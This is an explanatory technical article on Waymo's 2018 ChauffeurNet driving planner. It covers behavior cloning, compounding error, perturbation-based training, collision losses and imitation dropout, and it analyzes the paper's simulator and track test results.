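# ChauffeurNet: Waymo's 2018 driving model trained by imitation and synthesized perturbations

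## Why copying expert drivers breaks down

ChauffeurNet is a neural network that plans the path of a self-driving car. Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale built it at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, and published it in December 2018. The network learned largely by imitation, by predicting what human drivers did next in recorded situations. Waymo had millions of miles of these recordings, and neural networks trained on labeled examples already worked well in its object-recognition software. In *Learning to Drive* (2018), a Waymo blog post about the project, the team asked whether the recordings alone could produce a skilled driver.

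*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) reports that pure imitation was not enough, even with 30 million examples, or about 60 days of continuous driving. On a narrow street with a vehicle parked at the side, the imitating model would get stuck or hit the vehicle, although there was room to edge past. Other software had already located the objects in the scene, and a separate controller did the steering, so neither task explains the failure. The cause is a mismatch between how such a model learns and how it drives, which researchers had known about since around 1990.

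### A car 30 cm off center

A policy is a rule that turns what the car perceives into what it does next, and in this case the rule is a trained network. Behavior cloning is the simplest way to learn a policy from an expert. Engineers record the situations the expert faces and the actions the expert takes, then use supervised learning to train the network to reproduce those actions.

Suppose the expert keeps close to the center of the lane, and a cloned policy makes a slight steering error that leaves the car 30 cm to the right. The error is harmless in itself, but the expert was hardly ever that far off center, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do there. This difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy encounters when it drives is called distribution shift. The network's output is less reliable in the unfamiliar position, so the next error is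 likely to be larger, and at 50 cm there are even fewer examples. This process, in which small errors grow because each one leads the policy into less familiar situations, is called compounding error.

Open-loop evaluation can miss this problem because it compares the policy's predictions with recorded driving without letting them move the car. Every comparison starts from where the expert was, so the score averages thousands of tiny errors and never includes the 30 cm drift. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy's outputs move the car, in simulation or on a road, and the next input reflects the drift. A policy can therefore do very well in open loop and still leave the road in closed loop.

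### How bad it can get

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a bound on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restated. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses wrongly at a given step, measured in the states that the expert visits. Let the task last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. If J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) the expert's, then

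J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the probability that the policy departs from the expert at some point, which is at most Tε. The other comes from the fact that a single departure can lead to errors in up to T steps, because nothing in the policy's training guarantees that it will ever act correctly again once it is in unfamiliar states.

For one minute of driving at five decisions a second, T = 300. If one decision in 10,000 is wrong, ε = 0.0001. The chance of a departure from the expert's driving is then at most 0.03, and a departure can lead to at most 300 wrong decisions, so the bound on the expected number of wrong decisions is 0.03 × 300 = 9. If errors had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be 0.03. For two minutes of driving, the expected number without such effects would be 0.06, and the bound would be 36.

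This is a worst case. Some problems do produce a policy that bad, so the bound can't be improved in general, but in many tasks mistakes do less harm. Ross and colleagues also proved a bound of uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert could always undo the mistake within two seconds, or ten decisions, u would be about 10 and the bound 0.3. However, ε in this bound must be the error rate in the states that the policy itself visits, and recordings of good driving aren't enough to determine that rate.

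### Supplying the missing recoveries

The remedies are all meant to add examples of recovery to the training data. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) sorts them by the source of those examples. Engineers can alter existing recordings, vary the driving during collection, or let the policy drive and ask the expert what it should have done.

Altering the recordings is the oldest approach. Around 1990, ALVINN, a small network at Carnegie Mellon University, steered a modified Chevy van using camera images of 30 by 32 pixels. It learned in about five minutes while a person drove at 4 miles an hour. Pomerleau pointed out in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that this person kept to the middle of the road, so the network would never encounter a misalignment it had to recover from. His software therefore made 14 more images from each original, shifted by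 up to 1.25 meters and rotated by up to 6 degrees, and labeled each with the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. In a variant he described in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, the shifts came in steps of 25 cm, so a van 30 cm off center would have had a close match in its training data.

With this method, ALVINN drove for up to half a mile at 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed. But shifting an image changes little besides the car's apparent position. On a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, the network learned to steer by the ditch, and it swerved from side to side when the van drove back the other way.

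A quarter of a century later, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues applied the same idea at NVIDIA with a much larger network and about 72 hours of driving (*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, 2016). They wrote that a car trained only on human driving would slowly drift off the road. Two extra cameras, to the left and right of the central one, recorded real off-center views. Software simulated further shifts and rotations and labeled each view with the steering that would return the car to its proper place in two seconds. Because the software had no 3D model of the scene, it treated everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorted cars, poles and buildings.

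The NVIDIA team tested in closed loop before going on the road. Their simulator warped recorded video to match the virtual car's position as the network steered, and it counted an intervention each time the car strayed more than a meter from the lane center. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the real car steered itself about 98 percent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns. If each human takeover lasted six seconds, as the team assumed, that would be roughly one takeover every five minutes. Lane keeping also suits the method unusually well, because geometry determines the right correction for a shifted view but not for a misjudged gap in traffic.

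An expert can supply one. In their 2011 paper Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which works as follows:

1. The expert drives, and a policy learns from the recording.
2. That policy drives, alone or with the expert making a share of the decisions, and gets into states of its own making.
3. For each of these states the expert names the right action. At 30 cm to the right of center, this might be a slight turn to the left.
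4. The new pairs join all the earlier data, and a new policy learns from the whole set.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and at the end the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The data now cover the states that the policies visit. Ross and colleagues could therefore prove that, after enough rounds, at least one policy in the sequence has an extra cost on the order of uTε. Here ε is now the error that the best available policy makes on all the states collected. They tested the method on a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart.

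DAgger needs labels for the states where a half-trained policy gets into trouble. Collecting them on a road means letting that policy control a real car until it reaches those states, where a crash is dangerous, unlike in a game. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, listed this danger together with the computation needed to retrain after every round and the tedium for the people who supply the corrections. A driver who has to name the right steering angle while the policy steers also gets no feedback from the car. The work of collecting labels doesn't necessarily shrink as the policy improves, since a better policy covers more miles before it makes a new mistake.

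DART instead adds small random errors to the expert's commands during the demonstration. The expert has to correct them, and the corrections enter the data. Ideally the noise resembles the errors that the finished policy will make, but these can't be known in advance, so DART repeatedly collects demonstrations, trains a policy, measures how far the policy's actions differ from the expert's, and resets the noise to match.

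In a simulated humanoid walking task, the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5 percent, whereas the policies that DAgger had to run during training earned 80 percent less than the expert. When four people taught a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART did 62 percent better than behavior cloning on average. Neither task is driving, and the analysis assumes that the noise does not change how the expert behaves, but a person may well drive differently when the steering wheel twitches.

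### Why steering is harder than choosing words

The T²ε bound was long a standard argument for involving the expert during training. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) weakened that argument considerably. It analyzes behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss, a penalty that grows as the policy assigns less probability to the expert's action. The analysis bounds the chance of a departure over a whole trajectory, whereas the older one starts from the error at each step. In the example above, the demonstrations then control the 0.03 directly, and only the reward lost from a departure still grows with the length of the drive. The total loss of reward grows in proportion to T, or not at all if the total reward has a fixed ceiling. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not hurt performance.

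The result holds only if the policies that training can produce include the expert's own and the same parameters are used at every time step, as in an ordinary network. It also requires either a deterministic expert or a bounded total reward. If the expert acts partly at random and rewards accumulate at every step, growth can again be quadratic.

Both analyses assume that the policy matches the expert's action exactly most of the time. This is reasonable for chess moves or words in a sentence, but steering angles are continuous, and an error of a thousandth of a degree still counts as a mismatch. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that a learner can come arbitrarily close to such an expert on average and still have an exact-match error rate, ε, of 1. The classic bound is then larger than the worst possible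 cost, so it provides no guarantee.

Their main theorem shows that in some control problems, any smooth, deterministic imitator that learns only from expert data makes closed-loop errors that exceed the attainable training error by a factor of at least about 1.05 to the power T, until the errors reach a ceiling. For T = 300, that factor is over two million.

A simplified version of the argument shows why. Let x be a deviation in a direction the expert never strayed, and let u be the policy's correction. Suppose the next deviation is either 1.1x + u or −1.1x + u, and the recordings can't be used to tell which. When x is small, a smooth policy is approximately u = kx for some number k, so each step multiplies the deviation by either k + 1.1 or k − 1.1. Whatever k is, at least one of these factors has an absolute value of 1.1 or more. If the deviation grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, 30 cm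 becomes 94 cm in twelve steps.

The systems in the full proof are more benign than this one, since they settle down by themselves if the policy does nothing, but trying to match the expert destabilizes them. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, closed-loop performance got worse during training while the error on held-out expert data went down, and every learned policy performed worse than random control inputs.

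The theorem does not cover policies that are non-smooth, use the history of past states, or have randomness that depends on the situation, and it assumes that the learner does not know how the system responds to its actions. For systems that are unstable without the expert's corrections, though, the paper proves that changing the type of policy does not help in general. Expert data that are sufficiently spread around the expert's usual path do help, even with plain behavior cloning, provided that the expert stabilizes the system.

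It is hard to say exactly where a car fits in this scheme. Engineers know very well how a car responds to steering, so the theorem's worst case seems unlikely for lane keeping, but they know much less about how other drivers will respond. These results also describe only the worst case. Foster and colleagues saw no sign of exponential growth in their experiments with a walker, which also had continuous actions.

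Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that adding noise during the demonstrations can provide the missing spread. The system executes the expert's command plus noise, but the data record only the clean command. If half of the demonstrations are noisy and the other half are not, the policy's closed-loop error grows at most in proportion to T, as long as the expert stabilizes the system and both respond smoothly. This works because the noise enters through the same controls as the policy's own mistakes, so it pushes the system furthest in the directions where mistakes would grow fastest. The method needs only one round of data collection, without DAgger's repeated queries or DART's repeated tuning.

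However, noise in a nonlinear system shifts the path away from the one the undisturbed expert would take. A policy trained only on noisy demonstrations can keep an error that depends on the size of the noise, no matter how well it fits the data. The undisturbed half of the demonstrations removes this error.

All of this works only if someone can disturb the driver while the demonstrations are being recorded. Bansal and colleagues used driving that had already been recorded, and they wanted neither to put demonstrators into new situations nor to use reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. They perturbed the recorded trajectories instead.

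## 2018: how ChauffeurNet was built and trained

Bansal and colleagues released the ChauffeurNet paper on December 7, 2018, and Waymo published a blog post about it three days later. The paper also appeared in June 2019 in the proceedings of Robotics: Science and Systems, a conference in Freiburg, Germany.

ChauffeurNet's basic design dates back to at least July 2017, when Waymo applied for the patent *Neural Networks for Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (Ogale, Bansal and Krizhevsky, 2022). The patent describes a network that receives a drawn map, a route and the locations of nearby objects, and picks the car's future positions one at a time. Its example inputs also include an image made from laser range measurements, which ChauffeurNet does not use.

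### From a drawn scene to a path

Take a car traveling at 10 meters per second (36 km/h) along a two-way street. A vehicle is parked on the right 30 meters ahead, and there is a stop sign farther on. ChauffeurNet receives no camera images or laser measurements of this scene. A separate perception system first works out where the other road users are, and software then draws everything from above, in images of 400 by 400 pixels. Each pixel covers 20 cm, so an image covers 80 by 80 meters. The car always sits 320 pixels from the top edge, halfway across, which leaves 64 meters of view ahead, 16 behind and 40 to each side. (The formula in the paper for the forward range gives 16 meters, because it counts the rows behind the car, but the text correctly gives 64.)

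The images show:

- the roadmap, in color, with lanes, curbs, crosswalks and stop signs;
- the traffic lights, as shades of gray along the center of each lane, brightest for red and darkest for green or unknown;
- the speed limits, also as shades along the lane centers;
- the route, like the line in a navigation app;
- the car's own outline;
- other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, as boxes;
- the car's past positions, as a trail of dots.

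The traffic lights and the boxes come as sequences that cover the past second at intervals of 0.2 seconds. The trail of dots can go back eight seconds, but when the car is moving at 10 meters per second, the trail runs off the bottom of the image after 1.6 seconds.

In the example, the parked vehicle is a box about 25 pixels long and 10 wide, 150 pixels ahead of the car. FeatureNet, a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters all over an image), turns the drawings into features that summarize the scene. AgentRNN, a recurrent network (one that runs repeatedly, with each run building on the results of earlier ones), uses these features to plan the path.

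In each run, AgentRNN assigns every pixel a probability that the car should be there 0.2 seconds later. The most probable pixel becomes the next waypoint, or predicted position. Because a pixel is 20 cm wide, a small additional network refines the position within it. This network also predicts the car's heading and speed. AgentRNN's other main output is a map of the probability that the car's body will occupy each pixel.

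The software then marks the waypoint in a separate image used as memory, and AgentRNN receives this image in its next run, along with the latest map of the car's body. Ten runs produce ten waypoints, which cover two seconds. At constant speed, the car travels 20 meters in that time, two thirds of the way to the parked vehicle.

ChauffeurNet's engineers decided what its memory would store, whereas most recurrent networks have to learn this. The memory contains only the waypoints chosen so far. Ogale and colleagues argued that this external memory allows a smaller network that is easier to train. They also argued that it prevents the loss of earlier waypoints, since even good recurrent networks tend to lose information over long sequences.

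Finally, a controller works out the steering, acceleration and braking needed to follow the waypoints. Different vehicles may need different commands to follow the same path, which is one reason the team didn't train the network to steer directly. The whole calculation took 160 milliseconds on an NVIDIA Tesla P100 graphics processor, just less than the time between two waypoints. The ten runs of AgentRNN took 145 of those milliseconds.

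ChauffeurNet takes input that perception software has already processed and outputs a path, a combination the team called a mid-level representation. This means the network doesn't have to learn to recognize objects or handle a particular car. It also means the network depends on the perception system, since a pedestrian whom that system misses never appears in its input drawings.

### Sixty days of driving

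The training data came from random segments of real driving by experts. The team removed segments in which the car stood still for a long time. It also removed highway driving, which requires a longer view because a car traveling at 30 meters per second covers 64 meters in about two seconds.

The number of examples is given as 30 million in the paper's abstract and introduction, but as approximately 26 million in the section on data, with the same estimate of about 60 days. If each example stands for one step of 0.2 seconds, 26 million examples make 5.2 million seconds, or 60.2 days, whereas 30 million would make 69 days. The smaller number is therefore probably more exact, although the paper doesn't explain the conversion from examples to days.

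One input, the trail of dots marking the car's past positions, made imitation too easy. As the expert brakes for a stop sign, the dots go from 10 pixels apart at 10 meters per second to 8 pixels apart at 8 meters per second. In nearly every recorded example of a car about to stop, the dots are already getting closer together, so a network can predict the stop very well by continuing that trend, without using the stop sign.

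This shortcut fails when the network drives, because the trail now shows the results of its own decisions. The network has learned to brake only when the dots are unevenly spaced, but they stay evenly spaced until the car starts to brake, so it never stops. More data of the same kind would not help, since the shortcut works in those examples too.

The team addressed this with past motion dropout, in which the software erased the trail from a random half of the training examples, leaving only the car's current position. In those examples, the stop sign is the best remaining clue that the car will stop, so the network has to learn what it means. The other half keep the trail, which has other uses. For instance, it is the only input that shows how fast the car is moving. The paper shows one example without a trail where the probabilities for the first waypoint are spread out along the lane,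 because the car could have been going at many speeds. Once the software had picked a point, the later waypoints were much less uncertain.

### Displacing the car after the fact

Past motion dropout doesn't help a car that has drifted 30 cm off center, so the team had to create examples of that situation. The mid-level representation was most useful for this task. To show the scene from 30 cm farther right, software only has to redraw the same map and boxes from a different point. The top-down drawing is flat, so it avoids the distortions in the camera images that Bojarski and colleagues shifted. The network outputs a path, so a new path can serve directly as the training target, and nobody has to work out the steering.

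This advantage has since shrunk. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) describes simulators that reconstruct a recorded scene and produce the sensor data a displaced car would have received, and *RAP* (2025) does something similar with simplified 3D scenes.

Bansal and colleagues made their synthesized perturbations as follows:

1. Take a recorded trajectory and keep its start and end where they are.
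2. Move the midpoint by a random distance of up to 0.5 meters along each of the two axes, and turn the car there by a random angle of up to π/3, or 60 degrees, in either direction.
3. Fit a smooth curve through the start, the displaced midpoint and the end.
4. Discard the result if the curve bends more sharply than a set limit, since a car could not realistically drive it.
5. Add the rest to the training data, each with a tenth of the weight of a real example.

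In the paper's illustration, the midpoint is the car's current position. The trail of dots leads away from the lane center, the car sits to one side, and the waypoints the network must learn lead back to the center. Each example therefore contains both a drift and a recovery. The team gave these examples a low weight because half of each altered trajectory is bad driving, and they did not want the network to learn to drift.

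The displacement is never more than about 71 cm (0.5 meters along both axes). A car 30 cm off center is now well within the training data, but one that has drifted a meter still isn't. The rotation can have a larger effect than the shift. If a car 5 meters long and 2 meters wide turns by 60 degrees about its center, its corners reach 2.7 meters to the side instead of 1. Some perturbed cars therefore overlap a parked vehicle or a curb, and the team deliberately kept those examples. As Waymo pointed out, nobody wants expert drivers to nearly collide or climb curbs just to produce training data.

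The recovery path is a fitted curve that no expert drove or approved. This is the main difference from DAgger and from adding noise during demonstrations, where an expert provides the corrections. The difference hardly matters in an empty lane, because a driver would return smoothly to the center in roughly the same way. But if the displaced car is 50 cm too close to an oncoming truck, a driver might brake or move over much faster, while the fitted curve returns to the original path as it would on an empty road.

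The other road users also stay as recorded. A truck does not slow down, and a cyclist does not move aside, for a car that has come too close. Perturbed examples can therefore teach the network how to return to a path, but not how people react to a car that strays from one.

### Penalties for crashes and curbs

Training adjusts the network to reduce penalties called losses. Five of them are imitation losses, which measure how far the network's output is from what the expert did. They apply to the pixel chosen for each waypoint, the finer position within that pixel, the heading, the speed, and the area the car's body covers. The pixel loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct pixel, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

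None of these losses adds an extra penalty for a collision. If the expert passed a parked vehicle 40 cm away on its right, a path 50 cm farther right will hit the vehicle and one 50 cm farther left may be harmless, but the imitation losses can be the same for both. The team therefore added five environment losses, three of which measure where the car's predicted body overlaps something it shouldn't.

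Let B(x, y) be the predicted probability that the car's body will cover pixel (x, y) at a given step. Obj is 1 at pixels that another road user occupies at that step and 0 elsewhere. Road is 1 on the road and 0 off it. Geom is 1 inside a band that follows the target path and is as wide as the car, and 0 outside. W and H are the width and height of the image in pixels, and the sums run over all pixels:

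collision loss = (1/WH) Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

on-road loss = (1/WH) Σ B(x, y) · (1 − Road(x, y))

geometry loss = (1/WH) Σ B(x, y) · (1 − Geom(x, y))

Suppose the car in the example has reached the parked vehicle, and the network predicts a position 40 cm too far to the right. The car's body is 25 pixels long, and a strip of it 2 pixels wide, or 50 pixels in all, lies outside the target band. Half of that strip, or 25 pixels, overlaps the parked vehicle. WH is 160,000, so if B is 0.9 at all 50 pixels, the collision loss is 25 × 0.9 / 160,000, or about 0.00014. The geometry loss is twice that, about 0.00028, and the on-road loss is zero because the parked vehicle is on the road. Moving the prediction 20 cm to the left would eliminate the collision loss and halve the geometry loss, so training pushes the network in that direction.

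The geometry loss concerns only where the car goes. A car that brakes early but stays within the band pays nothing.

All three formulas contain the map of the car's body, but the controller follows the waypoints, which are a separate output. A collision penalty can therefore change the waypoints only indirectly, through the parts of the network that both outputs share or through the body map that AgentRNN receives in its next run. The paper doesn't discuss how closely the two outputs agree.

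The other two environment losses come from additional prediction tasks. PerceptionRNN, a second recurrent network, predicts where all other road users will be at each of the ten steps, and a small convolutional network predicts which parts of the image are road. Both take FeatureNet's features as input, so their errors also help train FeatureNet. The team believed that features good enough for these tasks would also be better for planning. But it always switched the five environment losses on or off together, so its experiments can't show how much the prediction tasks contributed.

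### Learning from a crash without copying it

Without the perturbations, the collision loss would affect training only in the early rounds, while the network's predictions are still poor. The expert drivers had no collisions, so once the network predicts positions close to theirs, its predicted car hardly ever overlaps anything and the loss is almost zero. Perturbed paths that run into other vehicles or over curbs keep the collision and on-road losses active throughout training.

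But the imitation losses also train the network to copy those paths. If a perturbed path clips the parked vehicle, the network gets one penalty for predicting the crash and another for failing to predict it.

With equal weights, the imitation loss outweighs the collision loss at a pixel where the perturbed path puts the car's body inside the parked vehicle. Without the factor 1/WH, which both losses share, the collision loss at this pixel is B. The imitation loss for the car's body is −ln B, which is zero when the network is certain that the car will be there. The on-road and geometry losses are zero because the pixel is on the road and inside the target band. The total, B − ln B, falls as B rises and is lowest at B = 1, so the network minimizes its loss at this pixel by predicting the crash with certainty.

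A simple fix is to halve the weight of the imitation losses. The total becomes B − 0.5 ln B, which is lowest at B = 0.5, so training now pushes the prediction partly out of the parked vehicle. A real network can't set each pixel separately, because it has to generalize across millions of examples, but the losses trade off in a similar way.

Bansal and colleagues tried this, and also an alternative they called imitation dropout. For each training example, the software randomly sets the weight of the imitation losses to 0 or 1 with equal probability, while the weight of the environment losses stays at 1. When the imitation weight is 0, only the environment losses count, so the network doesn't have to match the recorded position, heading or speed.

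Both methods have an average imitation weight of 0.5 and the same average effect on the network. With halved weights, the slope of B − 0.5 ln B is zero at B = 0.5, so this pixel has no effect on training. With imitation dropout, the slope at that point is +1 when the imitation losses are off, which pushes B down and away from the crash, and −1 when they are on, which pushes B up again. These effects cancel out on average, but each example gives a clear push in one direction.

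The imitation losses can't be off all the time. Without them, the network could reduce its collision, on-road and geometry losses to zero by predicting no car anywhere, because an empty prediction overlaps with nothing.

The paper reports that imitation dropout produced a better driving model than halving the weight, but doesn't explain why. *Reasonable Effectiveness of Random Weighting*, by Lin, Ye and colleagues (2021), offers a possible reason from outside driving. They trained networks on several tasks at once and drew the weights of the tasks' losses at random in every training step. On average this has the same effect as fixed weights, but it adds noise. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the noise makes training more likely to escape solutions that fit the training data but work badly on new data. In tests on image and language tasks, random weights consistently did better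 than fixed equal ones.

This may partly explain ChauffeurNet, but the two methods aren't identical. Lin and colleagues drew one set of weights for each training step, while imitation dropout draws a weight for each example, so some of its noise cancels out when a step uses many examples. Bansal and colleagues wrote that they still wanted to investigate alternatives to imitation dropout.

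## 2018 to 2019: what the tests showed and which limits the authors admitted

Bansal and colleagues trained five versions of the network, M0 to M4, to find out which parts of the training mattered.

| Version | Training | Weight of imitation losses | Weight of environment losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Behavior cloning with past motion dropout | 1 | 0 |
| M1 | M0 plus synthesized perturbations | 1 | 0 |
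| M2 | M1 plus environment losses | 1 | 1 |
| M3 | M2 with weaker imitation losses | 0.5 | 1 |
| M4 | M2 with imitation dropout | 0 or 1 at random | 1 |

M4 is the full ChauffeurNet. Every version, including M0, uses past motion dropout, so comparing them can't show how much that technique helps. No version uses the environment losses without also training on perturbed data.

### A simulator in which nobody reacts

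All five versions drove in closed loop in a simulator. Each run began with eight seconds of a recorded drive, long enough to fill in the trail of dots behind the car. The network then took control and planned a path, and a model of the vehicle's dynamics calculated where the resulting commands would take the car. The software redrew the scene from that position, and the cycle repeated until the recording ended.

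In this kind of simulator, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does, which is called log replay. If the network brakes two seconds earlier than the human driver did, the car behind keeps its recorded speed and may hit the tested car. Other cars also don't make room when the network edges into a gap.

This matters little in the team's three hardest tests, where the other vehicle is either parked or moving at a constant speed, but more in busy traffic. The team also had the network drive through recordings of real traffic that were kept out of training, but the paper provides only example videos of those drives, with no count of failures.

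All five versions did well in easy situations, including stopping at stop signs, stopping at red lights, and following straight and curved lanes. The team built 20 scenarios for each situation.

### Three hard tests

Each hard test also had 20 scenarios. Bansal and colleagues give the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of runs:

| Version | Parked car: passed / collided / got stuck | Displaced car: recovered | Slow car: slowed down / collided / got stuck |
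|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 4 / 10 / 6 | 0 | 15 / 0 / 5 |
| M1 | 11 / 9 / 0 | 10 | 19 / 1 / 0 |
| M2 | 8 / 12 / 0 | 10 | 19 / 1 / 0 |
| M3 | 11 / 9 / 0 | 20 | 20 / 0 / 0 |
| M4 | 18 / 2 / 0 | 20 | 17 / 1 / 2 |

In the first test, a vehicle was parked on the right shoulder of a two-way street, between the car the model was driving and a stop sign. The team used four locations and five starting speeds. M4 collided in 10 percent of the runs, and the other versions collided in about half.

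The perturbations alone (M1) stopped the car from getting stuck but hardly reduced the collisions. Adding the environment losses at full weight (M2) didn't improve on M1, which fits the single-pixel calculation in the previous section. Halving the imitation losses (M3) only brought the result back to that of M1. In this test, the collision penalty helped only when combined with imitation dropout (M4).

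Twenty runs is a small sample, though. If the runs were drawn independently from a larger set of situations, M4's 2 collisions would be compatible with a true collision rate anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval), and M3's 9 collisions with a rate from 23 to 68 percent. The difference between M3 and M4 is still probably real, because a difference at least this large would occur only about 3 percent of the time if both versions collided equally often. The difference between M1 and M2, 9 collisions against 12, could easily be chance.

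The runs weren't really independent, since each location appeared five times and each speed four times. The paper also gives only one set of results per version, so readers can't tell how much the numbers would change if the team retrained the same version.

Bansal and colleagues warned against reading the 10 percent as an absolute measure of M4's driving, because in some scenarios the car approached too fast to get around the parked vehicle. The paper doesn't give the distances, but a car 10 meters away and moving at 15 meters per second, for example, would reach the parked vehicle in two thirds of a second. To move one meter sideways and straighten out in that time, it would need a sideways acceleration of about 9 meters per second squared, roughly the limit for ordinary tires on a dry road. Braking equally hard, it would need 12.5 meters to stop. Perhaps no driver could have avoided M4's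 two collisions. The paper reports no results in these scenarios for Waymo's existing planner, an obvious comparison.

The second test started the car off center and at the wrong angle as it approached a curve. M0 never recovered, M1 and M2 recovered only in the half of the scenarios with lower starting speeds, and M3 and M4 recovered in every scenario. The authors believed that M3 and M4 did better because their training put more emphasis on the "imagination losses", presumably an earlier name for the environment losses.

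This is the clearest of the three results and also the least surprising, because the test resembles the perturbed examples that every version except M0 had trained on. The paper doesn't report whether any of the starting positions lay beyond the 71 cm that those examples covered. Even 20 successes out of 20 are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 17 percent.

In the third test, the car came up behind a slower one on a straight road. M3 slowed down every time, while M4 failed three times. In the two scenarios with the greatest speed difference, M4 tried to go around the slow car and grazed the left edge of the road. These are probably the two runs recorded as stuck. M4 may have learned to steer around obstacles so readily that it did so even when it should have braked. But a difference of three runs in 20 is weak evidence that M3 is better at this task.

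M0, which had no collision penalty at all, never hit the slow car. It stopped completely in five runs and stayed there.

### Better predictions, worse driving

The team also ran an open-loop evaluation on 10,000 examples of expert driving, measuring the distance between each predicted waypoint and the expert car's actual position. M0 had smaller errors than M4, so an engineer relying on this score would have chosen M0, even though it hit the parked car in half of its runs and never recovered from a displacement.

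M0 had the advantage because it was trained only to reduce differences from the expert, which is almost exactly what the score measures, while M4 trained without the imitation losses half of the time. When the team measured the same distances on perturbed examples, M0 did worse than M1, consistent with the two models' results in the recovery test.

A few months earlier, Codevilla, López and colleagues had studied the problem more systematically in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018). They trained 45 networks to steer from camera images in CARLA, a driving simulator, and compared each network's average squared steering error on recorded driving with the share of trips it completed when it drove in the simulator. For the half of the networks with lower steering error, the strength of the correlation in an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather was only 0.39, on a scale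 from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (perfect).

Two of their networks had similar errors on recorded driving, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A large but brief mistake in a turn has little effect on an error averaged over hours of driving.

The correlation rose to 0.77 when Codevilla and colleagues added recordings from two cameras angled 30 degrees left and right. These views resemble what a car sees after straying from the expert's path. Better test data can therefore solve much of the problem with open-loop tests.

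Open-loop scores also treat the expert's path as the only right answer. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they often penalize valid alternatives. A network that gives a parked car 30 cm more room than the expert did gets a worse score for it.

Newer open-loop scores also account for collisions and progress along the route. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight driving methods on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop one. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.90, though eight methods is a small sample. Some methods still ranked differently on the two benchmarks, and overly cautious ones did well on NAVSIM but lost points on Bench2Drive for driving slowly or running out of time.

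Waymo's researchers have since found that even simple distance errors can be informative under some conditions. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models with the same basic design on up to 447,000 hours of driving. As they used more computing power for training, open-loop errors and closed-loop failures both fell. The researchers suggested that earlier studies had found otherwise because they compared models with different designs, sizes or training objectives.

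M0 and M4 share a design but differ in their training objectives, so the two findings are compatible. Open-loop error can be a useful guide when engineers enlarge a model but can mislead them when they change its training objective. However, Baniodeh and colleagues counted a simulated run as a failure if the car collided or if it traveled much less or much farther than the human driver had. Their closed-loop measure therefore partly measured imitation, as open-loop error does, which makes the two more likely to agree.

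### Taking away the stop sign

A car can stop in the right place without its network having noticed the stop sign, so the team ran M4 in 20 scenarios with the stop signs drawn in and again without them, and in another 20 with and without other vehicles. Bansal and colleagues report correct behavior in every case. In Waymo's published videos, the car comes to a full stop at a stop sign but not when the sign is removed from the drawing. In another video, it stops for a light that is turning red instead of following the vehicles ahead.

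These tests are good evidence that M4 didn't rely on the shortcut that past motion dropout was meant to prevent, since a network that relied on it would behave the same with or without the sign.

But the team removed only things that should affect driving, so it didn't test whether M4 ignores irrelevant ones, such as a car parked in a side street. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, ran that kind of test on newer networks that predict a car's path. They asked five people per scene to mark every road user who might have influenced the driver. The researchers kept every road user marked by at least one person, on average only 13 percent of the total, and deleted the rest, which should not have changed the right path.

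It changed the distance error of every network tested, by 7 to 23 cm on average, or 25 to 38 percent. Most predictions hardly moved, but in some scenes the error changed by more than a meter. In one example, the network no longer predicted the right turn that the car made.

This doesn't prove that the networks relied on the wrong cars. The averages count improvements as well as deteriorations, and a scene with most of its traffic removed may be unfamiliar to a network. Roelofs and colleagues also found that the networks became less sensitive when they were trained on more data, or on examples with random irrelevant road users removed. Still, their results make it hard to infer from ChauffeurNet's 40 pairs of runs that it responded only to the right causes. The pairs show only that stop signs and other vehicles affected its driving as they should.

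### A minivan on a private track

After the simulations, the team replaced Waymo's usual planner with M4 in a real Chrysler Pacifica minivan, keeping the perception system and the controller. According to Waymo, the minivan followed a curved lane and handled stop signs and turns on the company's private test track.

The abstract of the December 2018 paper describes the model's test drives as driving "in the real world". For the June 2019 conference version, Bansal and colleagues changed the phrase to the more precise "at our test facility". A closed track has real tires, sensor noise and delays, but not the public's unpredictable behavior.

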